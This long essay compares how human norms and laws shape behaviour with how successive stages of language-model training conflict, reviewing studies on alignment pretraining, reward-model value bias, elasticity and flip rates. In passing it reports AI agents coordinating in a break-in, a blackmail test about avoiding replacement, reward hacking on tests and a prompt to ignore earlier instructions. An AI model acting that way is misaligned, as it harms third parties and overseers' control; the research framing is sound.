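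The objection is good, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in Oregon's fentanyl share arose this way. Using other measures of fentanyl, the three economists still find that deaths rose, and they estimate about 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023. Decriminalisation might also have helped fentanyl to spread, as City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* suggests, in which case adjusting for fentanyl would hide part of the harm.

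Comparisons with neighbouring states conflict. City Journal reports that the economists found no equivalent rise in California, Nevada or Idaho. *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon*, from the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for decriminalisation, describes the trend in those states as similar to Oregon's. *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (2026) found no significant difference between Oregon and its neighbours. It dates the turning point in Oregon's opioid deaths to December 2019, 14 months before the law took effect. That timing makes it less likely that the law started the rise, but the law could still have made it steeper.

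The reversal hasn't settled the question either. A year after possession became a crime again, arrests had risen sharply and overdose deaths seemed to be falling, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). But the Drug Policy Alliance reports a fall from about 1,900 deaths in 2023 to 1,480 in 2024, which began before possession was recriminalized. Deaths were also falling across the country. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, describe a drop of about 50% in deaths involving fentanyl between June 2023 and August 2025. Scientific American reports that in Washington State, where possession was briefly legal in 2021, deaths rose faster after it became a crime again.

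All of these studies count deaths, not users. If fentanyl makes each dose more dangerous, deaths can double even if no more people take drugs. So even if the highest estimate is right, we don't know whether the threat of arrest had been keeping people from using drugs or had affected deaths in some other way.

### Supply, enforcement and belief

The evidence that supply and price affect use is stronger than the evidence about punishing users. People in dry counties seem to have drunk more when the next county began selling alcohol, and most veterans avoided heroin when it became weak and expensive. Prohibition affected drinkers mainly by restricting supply, since the law allowed drinking at home and many states did little to enforce the rest. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that partial bans can improve health considerably without much enforcement. For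 example, a minimum drinking age can be applied in shops and bars without police searching homes.

Belief probably reduces drug use most among people who haven't tried the drug. Someone who thinks drinking is wrong and has never done it doesn't have to resist a remembered pleasure, and most of their friends may not drink either. It is less clear whether a law can create such a belief. Blocker thinks Prohibition did this for part of a generation, while Miron's results suggest that Prohibition had little effect on drinking. Comparing Americans who came of age in the 1920s with those born ten years earlier or later could test this. If Blocker is right, people who grew up under the ban should have drunk less than the others did at the same age, even decades after repeal.

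## Turning the human patterns into predictions about AI training

AI developers want a model to keep behaving well after they stop training it, so they would be interested in a law that left people with a lasting belief. The human cases suggest when this might happen. To use them, we have to decide which stage of training resembles a law, which resembles a belief, and which resembles an innate drive such as thirst.

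### The human cases side by side

| Case | What conflicted | What people did | What people wanted | When the pressure ended or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan fast | Norm against thirst | Went without water until sunset | Still wanted to drink | Drank slightly more than before the fast |
| Minor marriages in Taiwan | Parents' authority against a reluctance formed in childhood | Married | Desired each other less than other couples did | In private, had fewer children and more affairs |
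| Chili in Mexico | Custom against an innate aversion | Ate it | Came to like it | Missed it when they went without |
| Fines for foot binding | Law against custom | Took the bindings off | Often still wanted bound feet | Put the bindings back on |
| Alcohol prohibition | Law against a learned liking | Drank less, by a disputed amount | Mostly still wanted to drink | Drank more again over about a decade |
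| Heroin after Vietnam | Learned liking against price, disapproval and fear of arrest | Mostly stopped | Unclear | The pressure continued |
| Kamikaze missions | Orders, loyalty and belief against fear of death | Many flew | Varied from man to man | Some tried to land on the water |
| Outdated instructions to press a key slowly | Instruction against reward | Mostly kept pressing slowly | Not measured | Carried on |

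Norms, laws and orders controlled what people did in most of the table's cases, but researchers study fasts and suicide missions because people obeyed, so the table doesn't show that this is the usual outcome. The table leaves out small families because they lowered genetic fitness in Sweden without clearly going against any drive.

### Four rules and their exceptions

Norms change what people do more easily than what they want. Fasting Muslims still felt thirsty, and Taiwanese couples married without much desire for each other. The main exception is chili, whose burn people learn to enjoy, perhaps because it is harmless, whereas thirst signals a real shortage of water.

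People tend to drop a behaviour they only put up with once the pressure ends, and to keep one they have come to like. If we decide that a liking has changed only after seeing the behaviour last, this rule is true by definition, so we have to measure what people want beforehand, as Rozin and Schiller did with their crackers. The rule also has exceptions. The students in the last row kept pressing slowly with no sign that they enjoyed it, and most veterans gave up heroin although they had learned to like it.

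People tend to follow experience over instruction when the results of their actions are quick and clear. Galizio's participants dropped a false instruction once it lost them money, but the students who pressed slowly never saw what faster pressing would earn. People can also follow experience over instruction when the experience is weak evidence, as they often did in the urn games.

Lessons that fit an existing bias are easier to learn, as with the monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Practice can largely overcome a bias, as it did in the robot game, but the Brelands' pigs went back to rooting after weeks of success.

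### Which stage of training resembles what

According to *Formal Raising* (2026), the computing pioneer Alan Turing named three sources of an adult mind: its initial state, its education and its other experience. These are close to innate drives, cultural norms and personal experience. Writers on AI disagree about which stage of training supplies the equivalent of each.

One view is that pretraining resembles evolution. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls it "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, because it gives a model the built-in abilities that reinforcement learning needs as a starting point. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) likewise compares pretraining to what nature gives a child, and preference training to upbringing. In Freud's terms,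 human writing gives the model an id, full of other people's desires, and preference training adds a thin superego.

Patel objects that evolution gives people a way of learning but very little knowledge. Three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* estimates that people acquire about 99.9% of their knowledge during their lives. Karpathy partly agrees but replies that pretraining gives a model general ways of solving problems as well as knowledge.

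The knowledge part looks more like absorbing a culture, because a model that has read millions of sermons, recipes and arguments has learned norms from people. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models take in human values this way but have no drives of their own. An animal looks for water because its body has to keep itself alive, and a language model has no such need. Mossakowski and Grass partly disagree, because they expect capable systems to develop aims such as self-preservation, since these aims help with almost any goal.

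In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares the genome to the code that engineers write and the whole of training to one person's lifetime of learning, so no stage of training counts as innate. Buckman takes nearly the opposite position in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He compares all of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in every stage, to evolution, and he compares human learning to what a model picks up from the text of a single conversation. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* also treats training as a fast kind of evolution. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, partly because models, unlike babies,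 start from random numbers.

The choice affects what we should expect. Suppose a pretrained model agrees with users' mistaken beliefs 60% of the time, and preference training lowers this to 10%. The developers then train it on programming tasks where such beliefs never come up.

| Pretraining resembles | Later training resembles | Expected agreement after the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, which supplies drives | Norms and personal reward | Climbs back towards 60% |
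| Absorbing a culture | Joining a stricter community | Stays near 10% until something teaches flattery again |
| The early life of one learner | The later life of the same learner | Depends on how much training each stage gave, and how recently |
| Earlier evolution | Later evolution | Stays near 10% or drifts slowly, though a prompt can change it for one conversation |

None of these writers made these forecasts, which follow only if the human patterns carry over.

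### How much training it takes to undo a norm

The third row needs numbers, and Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, supply some with a simple model. An agent repeatedly meets the same situation, where it can either complete its task or obey a rule. It starts with no preference, and comes to choose each action about as often as the environment has rewarded it. Suppose people reward obedience *H* times, and a later environment then rewards breaking the rule *n* times. The agent's chance of breaking the rule is now:

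(1 + *n*) / (2 + *H* + *n*)

After 100 lessons in obedience, the chance of a breach is 1 in 102, or about 1%, and 100 lessons in disobedience would then raise it to 50%. The table also shows when a first breach becomes more likely than not, if someone checks one decision per lesson.

| Agent | Lessons in obedience | Opposite lessons until it breaks the rule half the time | Opposite lessons until a first breach is likely |
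|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The first breach comes early because small risks add up. In the second row, the chance of a breach at the twelfth decision is only about 11%, but by then the agent has had twelve opportunities. Running many copies makes the first breach come even sooner. With 1,000 lessons in obedience and 100 copies under observation, it is likely after 4 opposite lessons instead of 37.

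After each lesson, the forgetful agent moves a tenth of the way towards the behaviour that lesson rewarded. Extra lessons in obedience make almost no difference to it, because a handful of opposite lessons outweighs any number of earlier ones.

The two agents also respond differently to the order of lessons. An agent that remembers everything and gets 100 lessons of each kind breaks the rule half the time, whichever kind came first. A forgetful agent does whatever the last 100 lessons taught. The Taiwanese marriages suggest a third possibility, a sensitive period in which early experience counts most. Neural networks don't keep tallies as the agent in the model does, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with small networks don't establish how commercial language models work.

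### Whether human evolution is a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks developers who reward a model for pursuing one goal may end up with a model that pursues another. He points to human evolution, in which selection for genetic fitness produced people who use contraception.

Other people find the same history reassuring, because selection favoured particular traits, such as caring for one's children, and people still have them. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. The usual reply is that mismatch is still possible, since a model's trained habits, like human drives, could survive and yet have different results in new circumstances.

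The two sides largely agree about the drives. They disagree about whether what developers want is like caring for a child, which selection favoured directly, or like fitness, which people never wanted for itself. The answer depends on how developers score the model. For example, if a program scores code by whether it passes its tests, it rewards honest work only while that is the easiest way to pass.

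Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is very weak evidence either way about what AI will value. Evolution shaped people's wants only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's learning and rewards, and each brain then made perhaps a billion adjustments of its own before the next generation, whereas training changes a model's parameters directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who wanted it, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty. Modern people grew up in the modern world, so they are more like a new training run than a trained model moved to a new setting. Pope once gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting what AI will value and evolution about 4%, but later shifted towards evidence from machine learning.

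These are good reasons not to infer much from contraception. They don't weaken most of the other cases, because people learn to like chili or to distrust advice within one lifetime. Byrnes adds that engineers have always designed learning algorithms by hand, because the algorithms are simple enough to understand and would take too much computation to find by blind search. This is more relevant to how people will build future AI than to conflicts between the stages of today's training.

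### Proposals to raise models like children

If early lessons go deepest, developers should teach values from the beginning. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator. They would introduce the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, as something the narrator is reading today. Other passages would show the narrator learning about kindness from a grandfather, and the lessons would run from simple to difficult. They hope a model that learns values and skills together can't easily lose one and keep the other. They acknowledge that developers would have to choose the values at the start, and that such a model might be harder to adapt to other uses.

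Mexican children's gradual introduction to chili and the Muslims who never start drinking are encouraging examples for this idea. Foot binding is less encouraging, since mothers who had grown up with the custom stopped binding their daughters' feet once circumstances changed. The proposal also mixes timing with quantity. Values repeated throughout pretraining appear in far more examples than values taught in a short final stage, so a fair test would use the same number of examples early and late. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which pretrained behaviour was harder to erase than fine-tuned behaviour, but quantity could also explain that difference.

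Mossakowski and Grass put more emphasis on the later stages. They would begin with strict guidance and gradually let the model make more decisions, negotiating its goals with it. They predict that such models would be more stable, deceive less and cope better with situations that no rule covers. Children already have needs and attachments when they are given more freedom, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a model. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), which also favours teaching values in stages, concedes that even deep values may fail under stress, as they do in people.

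### Differences that affect the predictions

Human drives stay active for life, so a person who is fasting still gets thirsty. The pretraining objective usually stops applying when pretraining ends, unless developers mix some pretraining text into later stages. A habit from pretraining may remain in the model's weights, but the objective that produced it no longer reinforces it. This difference is the best reason to doubt the comparison between innate drives and pretraining in the first row of the table of correspondences.

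People also enforce norms on one another. A Chinese family that gave up foot-binding while others continued risked its daughter's marriage, but a model that breaks a rule usually faces no penalty from other models. That may be changing as developers run agents in groups. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation in 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents turned a shared software registry into a message board. About 700 of them later took part in a break-in at another company. Agents that can coordinate in this way could perhaps also enforce rules on one another.

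When enforcement ends, a model can't slowly return to old habits as drinkers did after Prohibition, because developers usually fix its weights before release. We can still test how it behaves when its input suggests nobody is checking, or how it changes when developers train it on something unrelated. These tests are the most practical ways to study a model's underlying tendencies, since its own account of them may only repeat what training rewarded.

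### Five predictions

The thresholds below are rough, but an experiment could clearly miss them.

1. A habit from pretraining should return more readily than one from later training. Developers teach one habit in pretraining and another in fine-tuning, reduce both from 60% to 10%, and then train the model on unrelated material. If pretraining resembles evolution, the first habit should climb above 35% and the second should stay below 20%. If both rise equally, the model is probably just forgetting its latest lessons. If neither rises, the comparison with innate drives fails.

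2. Penalties should suppress a habit, while good examples should replace it. Two models both reach 10%, one through penalties and the other by imitating varied examples of better behaviour. When the developers tell them that nobody will check, or make the habit far more useful for the task, the penalised model should show it at least twice as often. Equal rates would mean that the difference between fasting and learning to like chili doesn't carry over.

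3. Reinforcement learning should not overturn a rule that the model never breaks. Two models each make 10,000 attempts at tasks where breaking the rule scores higher. One starts out breaking it in a tenth of its attempts, so it soon discovers the higher score. The other breaks it once in 100,000 attempts, so it has about a 90% chance of never discovering this. The first should end up breaking the rule most of the time, and the second less than 1% of the time. The prediction fails if the second model gives up the rule anyway, perhaps because it learned to cut corners on other tasks.

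4. Ten times as much training in a rule should take about ten times as much opposing training to reverse, but should delay the first breach only about threefold. If reversal takes less than twice as much, the model behaves more like the forgetful agent.

5. Values taught early should be harder to reverse than the same values taught late. Developers place identical documents about honesty at the start of pretraining in one model and at the end in another, then count how many opposing examples it takes to halve each model's honesty. If the proposals to raise models are right about timing, the first model should need at least twice as many. An agent that remembers everything would need the same number in both cases, and a forgetful one would need fewer when the honesty lessons came first.

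## Testing the predictions on pretraining against later training

When developers train a model to earn a higher reward, they usually also penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. If this training works perfectly, each possible answer ends up with the following probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model initially gives a certain kind of answer 0.1% of the time, and *β* times that answer's advantage in reward over the others is 5. The answer's odds rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability to about 13%. If *β* times the advantage is 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 and the probability reaches about 96%.

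| Share before reward training | No advantage | *β* × advantage = 2 | *β* × advantage = 5 | *β* × advantage = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

So neither pretraining nor reward always prevails. A strong enough reward can overturn almost any habit, but if two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were. The formula also describes an ideal end point, which training may not reach in practice because a model has to try a rare answer before anyone can reward it.

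### Reward models that keep old values

The reward often comes from a reward model, which is usually a language model that developers have retrained on preference pairs to score answers. Pretraining can therefore affect both the reward and the model trained on it.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". On average, the top ten answers from a Gemma-based model included five words about relationships and none about achievement. Those from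 a Llama-based model included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in this way. Christian and colleagues also used the reward formula in reverse to calculate, from two models' probabilities, the reward that would turn one into the other. The reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom". "Love" ranked second to last among about 85,000 entries, just above a formatting mark.

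To see whether preference training removes the difference, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then levelled off. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team used a method meant to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

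These results show that pretraining can have lasting effects, but they may not involve much conflict between pretraining and later training. Someone who compares two answers about cooking or programming rarely reveals whether they value love above freedom. In the models of iterated learning, a learner who hears an uninformative remark relies on the prior, and something similar may be happening here. A harder test would train a Llama-based model on preference pairs that consistently favour love over freedom, and count how many pairs it takes to change the model's ranking.

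### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the pretraining text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. For other models, they added invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a dilemma and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout.

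The test consisted of 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. All the models then had the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by preference pairs. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had written matching documents. For the last column, they told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

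| Pretraining text about AI | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well at the very end | 1% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect that remained after post-training. Good examples throughout pretraining also reduced bad choices from 40% to 6% on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, so the models had not just memorised the right choices.

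The third row is much harder to explain. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than the one that had read ordinary text. If post-training only suppressed a tendency from pretraining, this model should have been among the worst. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they mention other research in which some exposure to toxic text made models easier to improve, perhaps because the models learned to recognise it.

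As with the reward models, later training did not oppose the habit very directly. The post-training included safety examples, but they did not cover the dangers in the test. If they had, the models might have differed less after post-training.

An effect of pretraining can also stay hidden until later training brings it out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose pretraining included, from the start, documents meant to give them a particular character. At the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance. After post-training designed to draw out that character, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The testing method differed between the two stages, so only the gaps between the two groups of models are comparable. Developers who tested these models only at the end of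 pretraining might have concluded that the documents had no effect.

### A larger model with reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how companies train their best models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added it. The researchers started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on those about badly behaved AIs, and left a third unchanged. They then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

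On the two-answer questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In five of seven chat tests, good and bad documents led to similar behaviour. The good documents led to better results in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the bad documents did so in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average. Behaviour in every chat test except the blackmail one improved during reinforcement learning.

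The documents may have taught the models how an AI behaves in stories like these, but little about how to behave in an ordinary conversation. This seems more likely than reinforcement learning having overridden what the documents taught, because the differences on the two-answer questions survived the same training. The amount of text may also have been too small for a model of this size, as OpenAI acknowledges.

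Reward can have broader effects when it targets the behaviour directly. In another experiment, OpenAI added a small share of tasks that rewarded beneficial traits to otherwise standard reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that the model's alignment also improved outside those tasks.

### The theory that models spring back

Prediction 1 concerns what happens when developers train a finished model on something else. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity.

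Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it into fewer bits. They imagine one model compressing three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and a tiny one that represents further training. If the pretraining data is *k* times as large as the alignment data, then adding a little of the third dataset has these effects:

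change in compression of alignment data ≈ constant × *k* × change in compression of pretraining data

Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as losses. If *k* is 1,000 and the constant is 1, further training that makes the model 0.0001 bits per token worse on pretraining text makes it 0.1 bits worse on alignment text. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

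The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are unrelated and that the probabilities of the texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed curve, called a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name these assumptions as the main limitation of the theory.

More seriously, the theorem assumes the model learns all three datasets at once, like the agent that remembers every lesson equally, but a real model learns them one after another and may give the latest the most weight. The theorem also doesn't show that old behaviour returns, since a model can forget how to give safe answers without going back to the answers it gave before.

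Ji and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved three copies of a model at different points during fine-tuning and collected each copy's answers. They then trained earlier copies on later answers, and later copies on earlier answers. The later copies had a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in one case the errors were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. This suggests that fine-tuning is easier to undo than to continue, but the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

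In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples did better at first, but they deteriorated faster before levelling off, and ended up worse. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

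The opposing examples taught the behaviour that was supposed to return, so it may have returned because of those examples rather than pretraining. The same pattern also appeared when Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained the model on negative film reviews first. Pretraining could explain both results only if it had left the model somewhere between positive and negative.

### An explanation without a pull towards pretraining

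Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound by the model's current state. In the simplest version of their formula, the pull is:

rebound = −*a* × *C*(good) + (1 − *a*) × *C*(bad)

Here *a* is the share of good answers. *C* measures how repetitive each kind of answer is, as the probability that two words drawn at random from the model's options at the same point in the answer match. A negative result means a pull towards bad answers.

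Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and that repetitiveness is 0.5 for good answers and 0.1 for bad ones. The rebound is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.44, towards bad behaviour. If the good answers were as varied as the bad ones, it would be −0.08. If instead 90% of the answers were bad and repetitive, and the rest good and varied, the rebound would be +0.44, towards good behaviour. The full formula adds the effect of the new training data, which can strengthen the rebound or cancel it.

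This accounts for a rebound in both directions and suggests teaching a norm through varied examples as a remedy. In their safety experiments, Huang and colleagues saw changes consistent with this. They also found that after other training had weakened a model's good behaviour, the model relearned it faster than it had first learned it. So training can leave a trace that a test of current behaviour doesn't detect, and a habit that disappears may not be gone for good.

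### The return that did not replicate

Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity without opposing examples by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of bad choices generally stayed where post-training had left them. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining is especially informative because its rate had fallen from 51% to 21% in post-training, so it had plenty of room to rise again.

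An earlier draft of the same study reported the opposite, a result the team now thinks was mostly noise. In that draft, the models trained on ordinary text and on documents about badly behaved AIs returned to their old rates after about 120 million tokens of similar material. The team later said the new test used roughly a hundred times more data, but the amounts stated in the two versions differ by only a factor of six.

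Besides the amount of further training, the revised paper also slightly changed the mix of questions and programming. The draft's models trained on the documents about badly behaved AIs only in about the last tenth of pretraining, while the revised paper's main models trained on them throughout. The draft added the good examples to text without other discussion of AI, while the revised paper added them to ordinary text. In the draft, the bad examples raised the rate of bad choices from 41% to 61% and the good examples lowered it to 4%. In the revised paper, the rate started at 45% and moved to 51% or 9%. The revised result is the better evidence because it comes from a longer test, but it doesn't rule out a return under the draft's conditions.

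These results may differ from Ji's because the further training was of a different kind. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that examples far from what the aligned model would predict do the most to make it revert. An unsafe answer is far from what a safe model would predict, but a correct answer to a programming question probably isn't.

### Scoring three of the predictions

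Prediction 1 was that a habit from pretraining would return at least halfway to its original level during unrelated training. The model that fell from 51% to 21% would have had to reach 36%, and it stayed well below that. The prediction therefore fails in the best available test, and so does the comparison between pretraining and a drive like thirst. The result fits better with the idea that pretraining resembles absorbing a culture. The test is only partial because the researchers did not teach a matching habit during fine-tuning for comparison.

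Prediction 4 was that a rule trained ten times as much would take about ten times as much opposing training to reverse. Ji and colleagues' experiments with film reviews and safety examples contradict this, since the models with more positive training deteriorated faster. Even the forgetful agent would do better than that. The experiments don't show whether extra training delays the first breach, which was the other half of the prediction.

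The evidence on prediction 5, that values taught early are harder to reverse, is mixed. Tice and colleagues' models made bad choices 9% of the time after post-training, whether they had seen about 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining or eleven times as many spread throughout. This counts against a strong sensitive period. But the late examples had brought bad choices down to 1% before post-training, so some of their effect wore off, while the effect of the examples spread throughout did not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also favours an early start, because documents added late in pretraining had little effect on models that had not read such documents from the beginning. Neither result tests the prediction directly, because neither measures how many opposing examples it takes to undo the earlier training.

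## Testing the predictions on the order of later training stages

The stages of post-training can also conflict with each other, for example when developers teach a model to be honest and then reward it for finishing tasks by any means. These conflicts are easier to study than conflicts with pretraining, because researchers can teach opposite answers to the same questions in two stages and see which answers remain.

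### Fine-tuning and ordinary preference data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a small Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and it reached that level in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same model gave supportive answers 15 points more often. Both shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the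 relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The main purpose of both collections was to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was a side effect.

Preference training on two popular public datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is slightly too strong, because one method raised support on climate change by 27 points with one of the datasets. But six of the nine changes in support they report for that dataset were 11 points or less. The effect was probably small because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style, so a model can't learn to change sides from most pairs.

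To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the same side as better for every prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. When the opposing answers were marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning, changed support by at most two points, whichever side was marked as better. PPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. A clear contrast between good and bad answers can therefore override fine-tuning, but only if the training method lets the model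 move far enough from its starting point.

Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety, so fine-tuning is probably important beyond opinions and small models.

### Undoing a preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models opposing opinions more systematically. They used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and mixed the groups' answers in 11 proportions, from all one group's to all the other's. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers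 that score better than the others.

They then tried to undo what the first stage had taught. They took 11 copies of a Llama model, whose preferences after fine-tuning ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and fine-tuned each one again. Whatever a copy's first preference, it ended up balanced when somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic.

DPO kept more of the first preference. Training on balanced examples left the copies close to their first preference, and copies with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become balanced. When the training included GRPO, no mixture could bring some copies back to balance. The first preference had the most influence when DPO came second and GRPO third. So the latest stage doesn't always override an earlier one, even when it directly contradicts it.

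### Models that agree but differ in stability

Two copies can have the same preference at the end of training and still respond differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues pushed each copy towards the other party's answers and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers on the preferred party's side that switched to the other side. The table gives the average flip rates after two stages of training:

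| First preference | Final preference | Prompt to ignore earlier instructions and switch | Last stage partly undone | More fine-tuning on the other side's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
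| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

The copies that had started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Those that had switched sides resisted the prompt but flipped often when the researchers partly undid the last stage, as expected, since that stage had made them switch. The final column, which shows the effect of further fine-tuning, is better evidence that the first preference had left a trace. The differences are modest after two stages but larger after three, when further fine-tuning flipped 83% of answers in copies that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28% in copies that had been Democratic throughout.

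A developer who tested the switched copies only with hostile prompts would have thought they were very stable. However, all these flip rates come from one 8-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions about party politics. The model had no task to finish and nothing to gain from either answer.

### Good conduct followed by task-only training

Brennan and colleagues study a conflict in which breaking a rule helps with the task. In their counting model, it takes 100 opposite rewards to reverse 100 rewards for good conduct, but a first breach is likely after only 12. The chance of a breach at the *k*th opposite reward is roughly *k* in 100, so the chances up to the *n*th add up to about *n*²/200. A breach becomes more likely than not when this total reaches 0.69 (ln 2), which happens when *n* is about 12. Because the total grows with the square of *n*, giving ten times as many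 rewards for good conduct delays the first breach only about threefold.

Developers could also give the agent a stronger bias from the start. If it begins as though it had already had 10,000 lessons in good conduct, and then gets 100 real ones, it takes about 10,100 opposite rewards to reverse its preference and 119 to make a first breach likely. But the agent would be just as slow to learn that the rule was wrong.

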